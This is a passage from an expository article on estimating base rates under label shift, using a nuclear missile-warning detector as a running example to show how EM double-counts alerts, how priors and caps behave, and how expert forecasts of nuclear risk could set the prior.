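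In *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, Hu and Barria (2025) compared batch and online versions of their method on CIFAR100, which has 100 classes. In one test, the most common class was 10 times as common as the least common in training and 50 times as common afterwards. The mismatch between estimated and true class shares, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.190 for EM, 0.079 for their batch method and 0.108 for their online method. Accuracy barely differed, at 63.4%, 63.3% and 63.1% respectively. When the training data were also imbalanced by a factor of 50, BBSE became unstable, with a mismatch of 2.264 against 0.339 for EM and accuracy of 45% against 53%.

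These experiments differ greatly from missile warning. Igiraneza and colleagues' standard tests used base rates in steps of one percentage point, so the lowest rate above zero was 1%. In the running example's ordinary year, attacks make up about 0.013% of warning events, which is 78 times lower than 1%. That rate also has to be estimated from only 78 harmless events.

### How a single alert sets the estimate

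The running example's alert, a report of 99.9%, has a likelihood ratio of 999. Write θ for the base rate and h for an event's likelihood ratio. The probability of that event's sensor data is then proportional to:

1 − θ + θh

Each event is an attack with probability θ, and its data are h times as probable if it is an attack as if it is harmless. Each event's likelihood is therefore proportional to 1 − θ + θh. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that maximizes the product of these terms over all the events.

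If the alert is the only event, the expression is 1 + 998θ, which increases with θ, so the estimated base rate is 100%. A likelihood ratio of 1.01 would give the same result. Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, shows that the estimate is strictly between 0 and 100% exactly when the average likelihood ratio and the average of its inverse both exceed 1. A single event cannot meet both conditions, so the estimate is either 0 or 100% unless the event's ratio is exactly 1.

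Running EM on a single event shows the mistake. The average in step 3 is then just that event's own posterior, which becomes the prior for the next round, so each round multiplies the odds by 999 again. Starting from the ordinary year's prior odds of 1 to 7,800, the probability of attack rises to 11% after one round, 99.2% after two, and 99.999% after three.

Now suppose that the alert is one of 78 events in a year, and that the other 77 look harmless, with likelihood ratios of 0.001. The quantity to maximise is:

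(1 + 998θ) × (1 − 0.999θ)⁷⁷

Taking the logarithm and setting its slope to zero gives:

998 ÷ (1 + 998θ) = 77 × 0.999 ÷ (1 − 0.999θ)

The solution is θ = 921 ÷ 77,766, or about 1.2%, which gives prior odds of 1 to 83. Multiplying these odds by 999 gives posterior odds of about 12 to 1, so the probability that the alert is an attack rises from 11% to 92%.

The estimator counts the alert twice. Without the alert, the estimated base rate would be zero, so the 1.2% comes entirely from the alert's likelihood ratio. The correction formula then applies the same ratio again. If EM starts from the ordinary year's prior, the alert's posterior rises from 11% to 59%, then 88%, then 92% as EM re-estimates the rate from it. The clinic's patients are also each counted twice, but with 1,000 patients, each one has almost no influence on the estimated rate.

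Counting alerts over a longer period confirms that 92% is wrong. Suppose that every attack produces an alert this strong, and so does one in every 999 harmless events. A century of ordinary years would have about eight false alerts and one real one. About 11% of the alerts would be real, yet the estimator would typically assign each alert a probability of about 92%.

The result depends on how much history the estimator includes:

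| Period | Events, including the alert | Estimated base rate | Alert's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert alone | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 days | 7 | 14% | 99.4% |
| One year | 78 | 1.2% | 92% |
| Ten years | 780 | 0.03% | 22% |
| Thirteen years | 1,014 | 0% | 0% |

None of these figures depends on the actual risk of war. A shorter period makes the double counting worse, though it might seem better suited to a crisis. At thirteen years the estimate drops to zero because it is above zero only if the average likelihood ratio exceeds 1, as Battey, McCullagh and Xiang (2024) show in *Non-standard boundary behaviour in two-component mixture models*. They also prove that more data would not reliably prevent false positives. If there are no attacks and the likelihood ratio has finite variance, a large sample still produces an estimate above zero about half the time.

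Other estimators are no more accurate. Suppose the detector flags 99.9% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless events, which gives the same likelihood ratios. With one flag in 78 events, the confusion-matrix method also estimates 1.2%, and with no flags it estimates −0.1%. It cannot produce the correct estimate of 0.013% because no values between those two are possible. LEIP would initially treat the 99.9% report as a confirmed attack and estimate a rate of one in 78.

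A confidence interval at least shows how uncertain the estimate is. If one of 78 events is flagged, a standard 95% interval for the long-run share of flagged events runs from 0.03% to 6.9%. If we allow for false flags, the base rate of attack could be anywhere from 0 to about 6.9%, and the posterior probability of attack given an alert could be anywhere from 0 to 99%. Even if the detector's error rates were known exactly, reducing the standard error of the base-rate estimate to the size of the true base rate would take about 69,000 events, or almost 900 years at the 1979 rate.

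Igiraneza and colleagues distinguish the underlying rate, which is the long-run probability that an event is an attack, from the realised share, which is the fraction of attacks in a particular sample. In this sample of 78 events, the realised share is almost certainly either 0 or 1/78, depending on whether the alert is real. Estimating it is therefore the same problem as judging the alert. The correction formula needs the underlying rate, and one year of events provides very little information about it.

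### Remedies and their costs

Given this alert, the correct posterior probability of an attack is 11% in the ordinary year and 94% in the 30-day crisis. If the earlier events look identical in both cases, as they may, a remedy that uses only those events will give the same answer for each.

#### Excluding the current alert

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to estimate the base rate from the other 77 events. But all of them look harmless, so the maximum-likelihood rate is zero. The posterior probability of an attack is then also zero, however strong the evidence, even when the attack is real.

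Averaging over all possible base rates, weighted by a prior, instead of choosing the best-fitting one prevents this double counting, because it automatically excludes the alert from the estimate of its own base rate. An event's posterior odds are then its likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds implied by the prior and the *other* events. But the answer depends largely on the prior. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible at first, the expected rate after 77 harmless events is one in 79, and the alert's posterior probability is 93%, which is as wrong as before even though no event is counted twice.

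A real attack could also produce many reports within minutes. If the estimator excludes only the latest report, the earlier ones can still inflate the prior, so it should exclude all data since the episode began. The drawback is that the first missile then cannot raise the prior for the second, so the system has to evaluate the reports together and allow for any errors they share.

#### A strong prior over base rates

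The prior can instead be strong enough that one alert changes the estimate only slightly. The estimates in the table come from adding imaginary past events, with the ordinary year's attack rate, to the 78 real ones, then using EM to find the best-fitting rate with the alert included.

| Imaginary past events | Attacks among them | Alert's posterior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92% |
| 78 | 0.01 | 85% |
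| 780 | 0.1 | 34% |
| 7,800 | 1 | 12% |

Only the strongest of these priors comes close to the correct 11%. The prior also has to reflect how rare attacks are. Many studies use symmetric priors, which treat all classes alike. Such a prior would raise the alert's posterior to 96% by adding just one imaginary attack and one imaginary harmless event. Hu and Barria's method repeatedly refits its prior to the current estimate, so the prior offers little protection against a false alert in the data.

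A prior with the weight of 7,800 events barely responds when the base rate changes. On the first day of a crisis, it would still give the alert about a 12% probability of being a real attack, instead of 94%. Even a confirmed attack would raise the estimated rate to only about one in 3,900, so the next alert with a likelihood ratio of 999 would have a posterior of 20%, which is unreasonably low after a nuclear attack has already occurred.

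#### A cap on change per day

Another option is to limit how fast the base rate can rise, for example by letting its odds at most double each day. On the day of the alert, the prior odds could then rise only from 1:7,800 to 1:3,900, which would limit the posterior to 20%.

The cap only delays the error. If the false alert stays in the data, the estimate can double again every day and will reach 1.2% within a week. Someone has to investigate the alert and delete it before then.

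If the cap also applies to a prior supplied by advisers, it slows the response to a real crisis. Moving from the ordinary year's odds to the crisis odds of 1 to 64 would take seven days. An alert with a likelihood ratio of 999 would give a posterior of 20% on the first day and 51% on the third, when the correct figure would already be 94%. A cap loose enough for a sudden crisis would let a false alert through. Any daily cap leaves the prior almost fixed during the attack.

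#### Estimating only the mix of harmless events

The estimator can also hold the chance of attack fixed and estimate only how common each type of harmless event is. There are enough data for this. If 60 of 78 events are test launches, their estimated share is 77%, with a standard error of about five percentage points. If officers later establish the cause of each event, a simple count is enough. Otherwise, EM can estimate the shares of harmless events while the expected number of attacks stays fixed.

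This information is useful, because both the mix of harmless events and their total number affect the posterior.

The detector could misclassify a real attack if it resembles something that has recently become common. If a country carries out many missile tests before attacking, the detector is more likely to classify the attack as another test, whether or not the country intended this. The estimator could also misclassify the first missiles of an attack as tests and then discount the later ones, so it should again exclude the current episode from its data.

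This remedy needs a separate estimate of the chance of attack. Heiser and colleagues assume that a classifier's users can get the new class shares from another source. For example, a country may have records of how common each form of a disease is but no diagnostic data on those patients. There are no comparable records of nuclear attacks. Unless someone raises the expected number of attacks when a crisis begins, the detector will keep using the figure for an ordinary year and will assign a real attack a posterior probability of about 11%.

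## Checking whether only the base rate has changed

The correction formula replaces the prior and keeps the likelihood ratio, so it works only if attacks and harmless events produce the same patterns of sensor readings as they did in the detector's training data. A crisis may change what countries launch, where they launch it from and how the sensors operate. The likelihood ratio may then no longer be 999, and the corrected probability may be wrong even if the expected number of attacks is right.

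### What a crisis changes

Both sides may launch more missiles for tests, training or show. A single Soviet training launch in March 1980 led to a threat assessment conference. Dispersed forces may also launch from unfamiliar places. If a detector has learned that test missiles usually rise from a few known sites, it will give a higher probability of attack to a training launch from a remote part of the ocean.

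Conventional missile fire adds many more events. U.S. Space Force (2025) reported that Mission Delta 4, the unit responsible for its missile warning, had tracked thousands of launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. The unit warns of both attacks on the United States and missiles in regional wars. After Iran's attacks on Israel in 2024, a Space Force commander said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* that crews must prepare to track many missiles at once instead of single launches. A salvo would be strong evidence of a major attack if judged by data from a quiet year, when most missiles fly alone, but it is much weaker evidence during a regional war.

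The warning system also changes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2nd space warning squadron*, crews refined their training, processes and equipment between Iran's two attacks that year. Commanders may move a radar or make a sensor more sensitive, and a more sensitive sensor would detect more events that are faint and harmless. Jamming can hide real objects from a radar or create false ones.

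Two types of sensor may record different numbers of missiles. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* inferred that US satellites detected about 200 launches in Iran's second attack, while Israeli radars detected 180, probably because 20 missiles failed soon after launch. A launch that appears only on satellites is probably a false alarm in peacetime, but in a salvo like this one it may be a real missile that failed.

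Real attacks may also differ from those in the training data, which developers have to simulate. China and Russia have tested fractional orbital bombardment systems, which put a warhead into orbit for part of its route and, according to the BBC's *'Sparring in space'*, are harder to track. A detector trained only on simulated ballistic missiles might give such an attack a low probability, and raising the prior would not make up for a likelihood ratio that is far too low.

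### Four kinds of change

Statisticians classify these changes by which probabilities stay fixed. Here x is the sensor data, y is the class, P denotes the old probabilities and Q denotes the new ones. P(x ∣ y) is the probability of the data given the class, and P(y ∣ x) is the probability of the class given the data.

| Kind of change | Formula | Example | What to do with the output |
|---|---|---|---|
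| Label shift | Q(y) ≠ P(y), Q(x ∣ y) = P(x ∣ y) | An attack becomes more probable, and nothing else changes | Replace the prior |
| Covariate shift | Q(x) ≠ P(x), Q(y ∣ x) = P(y ∣ x) | Some sensor patterns become more common, but each means the same as before | Leave it alone |
| Change in the data a class produces | Q(x ∣ y) ≠ P(x ∣ y), Q(y) = P(y) | More test launches resemble attacks | Replace the likelihood ratio |
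| Joint shift | Q(x, y) ≠ P(x, y), with neither conditional probability fixed | An attack becomes more probable, and more test launches resemble attacks | Replace both |

Label shift is the natural starting assumption when the class causes the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of diseases, which cause symptoms, and attacks likewise cause sensor data. But the data each class produces can still change. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, notes that without labels for the new data, nobody can know in advance whether label shift or covariate shift has occurred, even though the two assumptions often lead to very different estimates.

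Tasche also derives a correction that covers every kind of change, provided that nothing happens in the new conditions that was impossible in the old ones. For two classes, it adds one factor to the usual formula:

corrected odds = old likelihood ratio × odds of the new prior × (change for attacks ÷ change for harmless events)

Each "change" is the factor by which the probability of the observed data has changed within that class. Under label shift, both equal 1. They also cancel out whenever they are equal, so a new sensor setting that makes a pattern twice as common in both classes leaves the adjustment correct.

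### A changed mix of harmless events

Suppose that the running example's detector issues an alert, a report of 99.9%, for 99.9% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless events. The rate for harmless events is an average over their types:

P(alert ∣ harmless) = sum over types of [share of type × P(alert ∣ type)]

Suppose also that 1% of harmless events are lookalikes, such as training launches on unusual paths, and that the detector issues alerts for 10% of these lookalikes and for no other harmless events. If lookalikes rise to 10% of harmless events, the alert rate for harmless events rises from 0.1% to 1%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 999 to about 100, even though each type of event looks the same as before.

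The 30-day crisis raises the prior odds about 120-fold, but the changed mix lowers the posterior odds by a factor of 10. The alert's posterior is 61%, compared with 94% if the mix had stayed the same and 11% in the ordinary year. It doesn't matter whether the extra lookalikes replace other events or add to them, because the posterior depends only on the expected numbers of real and false alerts, which are now about 0.1 and 0.064 over the 30 days. If a country suspended its exercises during the crisis, the ratio would rise instead.

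A change in how often attacks cause alerts can matter most when there is no alert. Suppose jamming halved the share of attacks that cause an alert, while harmless events caused alerts as often as before. In the crisis, the probability of an attack given an alert would fall only from 94% to 89%, but the probability of an attack given an event without an alert would rise from 1 in 64,000 to about 1 in 130.

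### What unlabelled events can show

Many tests for a changed base rate assume label shift but cannot check it. Lipton, Wang and Smola's *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) compares a classifier's outputs on old and new data and treats a difference as a change in the class shares. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains that this inference requires each class to produce the same data as before.

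Suppose the share of events with an alert rises from 0.1% to 1%. If attacks and non-attacks each trigger alerts at the same rates as before, attacks must now make up about 0.9% of events, and about 90% of alerts are real. But if non-attacks that resemble attacks have become ten times as common, there may be no attacks. Both explanations predict the same alerts, so recording more events would not show which is correct.

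Tasche proves a more general version of this for factorizable joint shift, in which the change splits into one factor for the data and one for the class:

Q(x, y) ÷ P(x, y) = g(x) × b(y)

With two classes, any base rate between 0 and 100% can then fit the same unlabelled data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) likewise shows that, without some assumption linking the old and new data, even unlimited unlabelled data cannot reveal how each class has changed.

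A test can still find some violations of label shift. Under label shift, the new outputs must be a mixture of the old outputs for the two classes. The test in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) finds the mixture that fits best, measures how much the new outputs differ from it, and uses simulations to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. It could detect jamming that produced many outputs typical of neither class. It would miss lookalikes whose outputs match those of attacks, because the new outputs would still be a mixture of the old ones. Vaz and colleagues acknowledge that data can pass their test when the assumption of label shift is false.

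Other tests detect any change in the data, without identifying its kind. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, altered two sets of images by adding noise, rotating them or removing part of one class, then measured how often various tests detected the changes. The table gives the results for their best method overall, with the time it would take for the same number of warning events to occur at the 1979 rate.

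| New examples | Time at 78 events a year | All changes detected | Changes to 10% of examples detected | Large changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 days | 19% | 11% | 32% |
| 100 | 15 months | 47% | 25% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 13 years | 70% | 54% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 128 years | 79% | 66% | 100% |

The 30-day crisis produces only about six harmless events. Newer methods need fewer examples than older ones, but still more than six. When slight noise was added to images, Rabanser and colleagues' method detected none of the changes from 10 images and 3% from 50. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) detected 20% and 33%. *MAGDiff* (2023), which compares a neural network's internal activity, began to detect weak noise at around 100 images, while a standard method failed to detect it even with its largest sample.

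### What labelled events can show

Officers can often establish the cause of an event afterwards and label it accordingly. A test can then compare old and new data within each class. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that shuffles the tags "old" and "new" among events of the same class and checks whether the two groups differ more under the real tags than under the shuffled ones. The paper's simulations used samples of 500 to 2,500.

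Polo and colleagues also applied their tests to Brazilian credit records, using 20,000 people per month. After Covid-19 reached Brazil, more of the total change came from shifts in the rate of late payment and in how likely a person with a given financial record was to pay late. They suspect that relief measures such as longer payment periods contributed. Governments also respond to military crises, and their responses may similarly change what sensor data mean.

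Han and colleagues calculate how many labelled examples a system needs to set a useful threshold that includes at least a share 1 − α of each class, with confidence 1 − δ. For K classes, the minimum number per class is:

ln(δ ÷ 2K) ÷ ln(1 − α)

For two classes, 90% of each class and 90% confidence, this gives 36 examples per class after rounding up. Collecting 36 harmless events would take over five months at the 1979 rate, and collecting 36 attacks would be impossible.

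A smaller sample may be enough to check a specific prediction. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) tests a correction that experts fixed before seeing the new data. After each labelled event, the test divides the corrected model's probability for the outcome by the old model's, then multiplies a running product by this ratio. If the old model is right, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, so users can check it after every event.

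Suppose advisers predict that lookalikes will rise from 1% to 10% of harmless events. Each lookalike multiplies the product by 10, and each other harmless event multiplies it by 0.91, so the product needs at least two lookalikes to pass 20. Even if the advisers are right, the chance of two or more lookalikes in the 30-day crisis is only about 14%. By Choi's approximation, confirming their prediction would take about 21 events on average, or more than three months.

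Confirming the higher rate of attack would be even harder. One confirmed attack would multiply the product by only about 8, because the crisis model gives an alert that turns out to be a real attack a probability of 94% and the ordinary model gives it 11%. The test would therefore need two confirmed attacks. Even then, as Choi points out, a positive result would support the direction of the correction but would not establish its exact size.

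### Correcting without a conclusive test

Developers can make the correction less dependent on such tests by giving each type of harmless event its own class. A changed mix is then a change in class shares, which the formula for several classes can handle. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes the underlying assumption, sparse joint shift, with a disease whose frequency changes differently in each age group while its symptoms stay the same for a given age. For warning events, z is the type of event:

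Q(x ∣ y, z) = P(x ∣ y, z)

Such categories have a precedent in US Strategic Command's measures of its warning systems, which include taxonomies of missile types, according to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM strategic instruction 534 16 missile EW and NC3*. If the other side announces an exercise, analysts could raise the expected number of lookalikes without waiting for several to occur.

Extra classes help only with types of event that someone has foreseen. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examined groups of patients whose records used different sets of tumour subtypes. The statistical procedures it tested did not detect that a subtype was missing, so researchers had to learn this from the documentation. Similarly, the operators of a warning system would need intelligence about new weapons to learn which attacks are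 missing from its training data.

A simulated crisis can supply far more events than a real one. Developers could simulate exercises, jamming, relocated radars and regional missile fire, then measure how often each causes an alert. To set a threshold that includes 99.9% of each of two classes, Han and colleagues' formula requires about 3,700 examples per class, which is feasible only in simulation. Recordings of real salvos can help developers check whether the simulations are realistic, although the recorded attacks were conventional.

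Heiser and colleagues adjust predicted probabilities to match the known share of each class. Their method assumes no particular kind of shift, but it guarantees a lower average error only if the share of attacks is exact, and officers can't know the exact share before they have judged the alert.

The remaining uncertainty calls for a range of likelihood ratios in place of a single figure. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) describes relaxed label shift, which allows each class's data to change by a limited amount, for instance because hospitals use different equipment. If D measures the distance between the old and new data for a class, the largest distance for any class must be no more than ε:

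max over y of D(P(x ∣ y), Q(x ∣ y)) ≤ ε

A small ε can still allow a large error when alerts are rare. In the example, the share of harmless events that cause an alert rose by less than one percentage point, yet the likelihood ratio fell tenfold. The limit should therefore apply to the false-alert rate. If rehearsals indicate that this rate could be from 0.1% to 1% in a crisis, the likelihood ratio is between about 100 and 999, and the posterior probability of attack given the alert is between 61% and 94%. If advisers also can say only that the chance of attack over the 30 days is between 1% and 10%, the posterior range widens to between 13% and 94%.

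## Obtaining a prior from intelligence and political judgement

The prior probability of attack in a crisis has to come from people who read the intelligence and judge what another government intends, because records of past warning events cannot supply it. Officials have given numerical estimates of nuclear danger since at least 1962, but those estimates usually describe a different event from the one a missile-warning detector evaluates.

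### Numbers that officials have used

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy thought the odds that the Soviet Union would go to war were between one in three and even, according to a 1965 biography by Theodore Sorensen, a close adviser. He gave this estimate after the crisis, and it was for war in general rather than a nuclear attack on the United States.

Kennedy's advisers also reasoned about probabilities during the Cuban missile crisis, whether or not they used figures. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), a study of how experts estimate the danger of nuclear war, quotes a history of the crisis by James Blight and David Welch. In that account, the hawks wanted whatever was most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted whatever carried the least risk of nuclear war, even if it was less likely to remove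 the missiles. The two groups could therefore have disagreed about what to do even if they had agreed on every probability.

The best-known recent figures concern Ukraine. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that in autumn 2022 US intelligence saw a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. President Biden reportedly spoke of "Armageddon" after a briefing on this intelligence, and the fear apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. In early 2025, Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged that such concerns were one reason the US was reluctant to give Ukraine long-range weapons, and said that even a rise from 5% to 15% in the chance of Russian nuclear use would be extremely serious.

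The 50% chance of nuclear use applied only if the encirclement happened. If the encirclement had a 20% chance, it would have added 10 percentage points to the overall risk. Blinken's remark was hypothetical, so it is not evidence that any agency estimated 5% or 15%. A rise from 5% to 15% would multiply the odds by about 3.4, whereas the alert in the running example multiplies them by 999.

Public estimates in 2022 were no more reliable. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* lists figures of 10–20%, 16.8% and 20–25%, and suggests that some people probably inflated their estimates to push policymakers to act.

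An imprecise estimate can still influence decisions like these. A government that fears nuclear use may warn its adversary or withhold a weapon whether the risk is 5% or 15%. An estimate used to interpret a missile alert must meet a stricter standard, and it must first refer to the right event.

### From nuclear use to an attack on the United States

An estimate of "nuclear use in this crisis" needs several changes before it can serve as the expected number of attacks in the running example's prior odds.

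The biggest change needed when using expert estimates is to separate an attack on the United States from other nuclear use. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops on US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. It gave 36 experts hypothetical crises that each began with 25 deaths, and asked how likely each crisis was to escalate through five steps: 100 more deaths, an adversary nuclear alert, adversary nuclear use in the region, US nuclear use and, finally, adversary nuclear use against a US state. Any detonation outside the adversary's own territory counted as use, even a test in a remote place. Participants generally thought that a test or demonstration was the most likely way for a conflict to turn nuclear, so much of the probability of "use" did not involve a missile aimed at the United States.

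In about two-thirds of cases, participants' estimates also implied that a nuclear war would most probably stop at regional use and was least likely to reach a US state. By those estimates, fewer than a third of nuclear wars would include an attack on a US state. The full calculation is:

chance of attack on the United States = chance of regional use × chance that it spreads + chance of attack by any other route

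The last term covers, for example, an attack without any earlier nuclear use.

Suppose, for illustration, that regional use has a 10% chance of leading to an attack on the United States, and that no other route adds to the risk. The table applies Blinken's two figures to the 30-day crisis, which has 6.4 harmless events and an alert with a likelihood ratio of 999.

| How the estimate of nuclear use enters the calculation | Posterior if use has a 5% chance | Posterior if use has a 15% chance |
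|---|---|---|
| As the chance that this event is an attack | 98% | 99.4% |
| As the chance of an attack on the United States during the crisis | 89% | 96% |
| After multiplying by the 10% chance that use spreads | 44% | 70% |

Leaving out the conversion makes the attack look almost certain. It also understates the effect of the intelligence, because a threefold rise in the danger then raises the posterior by about one percentage point instead of 26.

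On the same assumptions, the 10% chance of attack in the running example is very high, because regional nuclear use would have to be certain. Even the 50% estimate for Kherson would give only a 5% chance of attack, and a posterior of 89%.

The prior also depends on the period it covers. The Carnegie Endowment asked about the whole duration of each crisis. Some nuclear experts, who expected events to move quickly, said that a one-year limit would hardly have changed their answers, while forecasters said it would have lowered theirs. PAX sapiens' *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026), a forecasting study, gives a baseline risk of nuclear conflict of 1.3% through 2030, or about 0.02% a month if spread evenly. But the study finds that acute crises raise the danger more than changes in doctrine or signalling do, so a monthly average would be too low for a crisis and too high for a quiet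 month.

Advisers should make two smaller adjustments to the prior. They should count only attacks that the detector could register, which excludes a bomb dropped by an aircraft because it would never appear as a missile launch. They should also estimate the prior without using the alert itself, to avoid counting it twice.

### Two-stage updating

An estimate of the chance of attack usually depends on how the adversary's intentions are interpreted. A government that sends its missile submarines to sea may be preparing to attack, or it may be bluffing and want the other side to notice. Advisers who disagree about this will give very different probabilities.

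Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck proposed a way to handle this disagreement in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford study of the US warning system. They note that the evidence behind such probabilities may be thin, which makes the figures "fuzzy". Their method uses rival hypotheses about the adversary, each with its own chance of attack. When a signal arrives, analysts first update the probability of each hypothesis, then the chance of attack under each. The posterior is the average of the updated chances of attack, weighted by the updated probabilities of the hypotheses.

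Suppose that advisers in the 30-day crisis see a 20% chance that the adversary is preparing to attack and an 80% chance that it is bluffing. They put the chance of attack at 42% if it is preparing and 2% if it is bluffing, since a bluff can go wrong. The weighted average is the 10% used earlier. Suppose also that every attack produces an alert, and that one in every 999 harmless events does too. The table shows what to expect in 1,000 such crises.

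| | Preparing to attack | Bluffing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Attacks, all with alerts | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Harmless events | 1,282 | 5,129 | 6,411 |
| False alerts | 1.3 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 98% | 76% | 94% |

About 85 of the 106 alerts occur when the adversary is preparing to attack. In the first stage, an alert therefore raises the probability that the adversary is preparing from 20% to 80%. In the second stage, the chance that the alert is real is 98% if the adversary is preparing and 76% if it is bluffing. Weighting these by 80% and 20% gives 94%, the same posterior that a single prior based on a 10% chance of attack produces.

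This always happens when the likelihood ratio is the same under every hypothesis. Write wᵢ for the share of warning events that occur under hypothesis i, θᵢ for the share of those events that are attacks, and h for the likelihood ratio. The first stage multiplies each wᵢ by 1 − θᵢ + θᵢh and rescales the results to add up to 1. The second stage gives a chance of attack of θᵢh ÷ (1 − θᵢ + θᵢh). When we multiply the two, the expression 1 − θᵢ + θᵢh cancels, which leaves:

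posterior = Σ wᵢθᵢh ÷ Σ wᵢ(1 − θᵢ + θᵢh) = θ̄h ÷ (1 − θ̄ + θ̄h)

Here θ̄ = Σ wᵢθᵢ is the average prior, and the individual values of θᵢ no longer appear. If there were a 10% chance that the adversary was certain to attack and a 90% chance that it never would, the posterior after one alert would still be 94%.

#### When the spread still matters

The result changes if the likelihood ratio differs between the hypotheses. A bluffing government might launch missiles for show. If this made false alerts ten times as common only under the bluffing hypothesis, there would be about 53 false alerts for every 100 real ones, and the posterior would fall to 66%. If only a government preparing to attack carried out extra launches, perhaps as cover, the posterior would be 85%. The average prior is 10% in both cases.

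The spread also determines how far new intelligence should move the prior. If a report of unusual activity at warhead storage sites is four times as probable when the adversary is preparing to attack as when it is bluffing, receiving the report makes the two hypotheses equally probable. The average chance of attack then rises from 10% to 22%, and the posterior probability of attack after an alert rises to 97%. Advisers who had agreed only on a single figure of 10% could not work out how much to change it in response to the report.

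An alert can also be evidence about the adversary. If a separate event sets off a second alert before officers have resolved the first, they should judge the second as if the chance of attack were 34%, because the first alert made the more dangerous hypothesis more probable. This assumes that the same fault did not cause both alerts. Once officers find that the first alert was false, the probabilities of the two hypotheses return to 20% and 80%, because false alerts are equally common under both.

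Finally, the spread affects whether to wait for more information. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* raises the question of how uncertainty about the probabilities should influence such a high-stakes decision. In the example, learning the adversary's true intentions would change the 94% to either 98% or 76%, which might justify a delay if the lower figure would lead to a different decision. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) later modelled a similar choice for an intelligence analyst before Pearl Harbor, who could warn immediately or wait.

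### Combining advisers who disagree

Forecasters' actual estimates differ by far more than 42% and 2% do. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their highest estimate, 0.02%, was four million times the lowest. For one of the Carnegie Endowment's China scenarios, estimates of the chance of nuclear use against a US state differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

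Part of this gap comes from multiplying several small probabilities. A participant who sees a 10% chance of escalation at each of five steps arrives at 1 in 100,000, while one who sees a 1% chance arrives at 1 in 10 billion. Nuclear specialists and expert forecasters did not give systematically different answers, so profession did not explain the differences.

The choice of average then becomes very important. Suppose that five advisers put the chance of attack over 30 days at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.1%, which gives the alert a posterior of 13%. The mean is 2.2%, nine-tenths of which comes from one adviser, and it gives a posterior of 78%.

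Whether to use the mean or the median of the advisers' estimates depends on why they disagree. If each has a different theory of the adversary, and each theory is equally likely to be true, two-stage updating requires the mean. If they share a theory but turn it into numbers carelessly, the median is safer because one bad estimate can't dominate it. The Carnegie Endowment used medians for most of its results, but it was summarising opinion, not setting a prior for a warning system.

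The workshops offer some evidence of both causes. Some participants struggled with conditional probabilities even after practising them, which probably added errors. But they also disagreed about how a war would unfold. On average, a participant's estimates implied a 70–75% chance that any attack on a US state would follow that participant's favoured sequence of steps. In each scenario, participants favoured at least five different sequences between them. In a North Korean scenario, one participant was almost certain that such an attack would come without any intermediate step, while another was certain that it would come only after all of them. These are rival theories, so discarding the highest estimates by taking a median would be hard to justify.

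A Carnegie Endowment study recommends that leaders ask for the range of individual estimates behind any agreed figure, and ask advisers, separately if possible, which route to nuclear war each considers most likely. The answers would help leaders tell whether advisers disagree about the adversary or only about arithmetic. The study acknowledges that this may be difficult in a crisis, when time is short and advisers may want to shield a leader from uncertainty.

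### How accurate low-probability forecasts are

Research on ordinary political forecasts is mixed. Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and events they had given no chance of happening happened about 15% of the time. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very well calibrated. The main fault was underconfidence, meaning the analysts' probabilities were not extreme enough.

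Neither result transfers easily to nuclear attack. Many of Tetlock's questions were about whether a trend would continue, rise or fall, so even the outcomes that experts ruled out were fairly ordinary. The 15% is a reason to avoid saying "never", but it does not mean that a nuclear attack that advisers call impossible has a 15% chance of happening. An underconfident analyst who habitually says 5% when the true figure is 1% does little harm on most questions, but would make the prior for an attack five times too high.

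Skilled forecasters can generally tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance, according to Carnegie Endowment, which expects subject specialists to be less well calibrated. There is less reason to trust anyone's distinction between 1% and 0.1%, partly because getting it right barely improves a forecaster's score under common scoring methods. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% scores worse by only 0.00008 on average. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% worsens the average score by 0.01, over 100 times as much. In the 30-day crisis, however, raising the chance of attack from 0.1% to 1% raises the alert's posterior from 13% to 61%.

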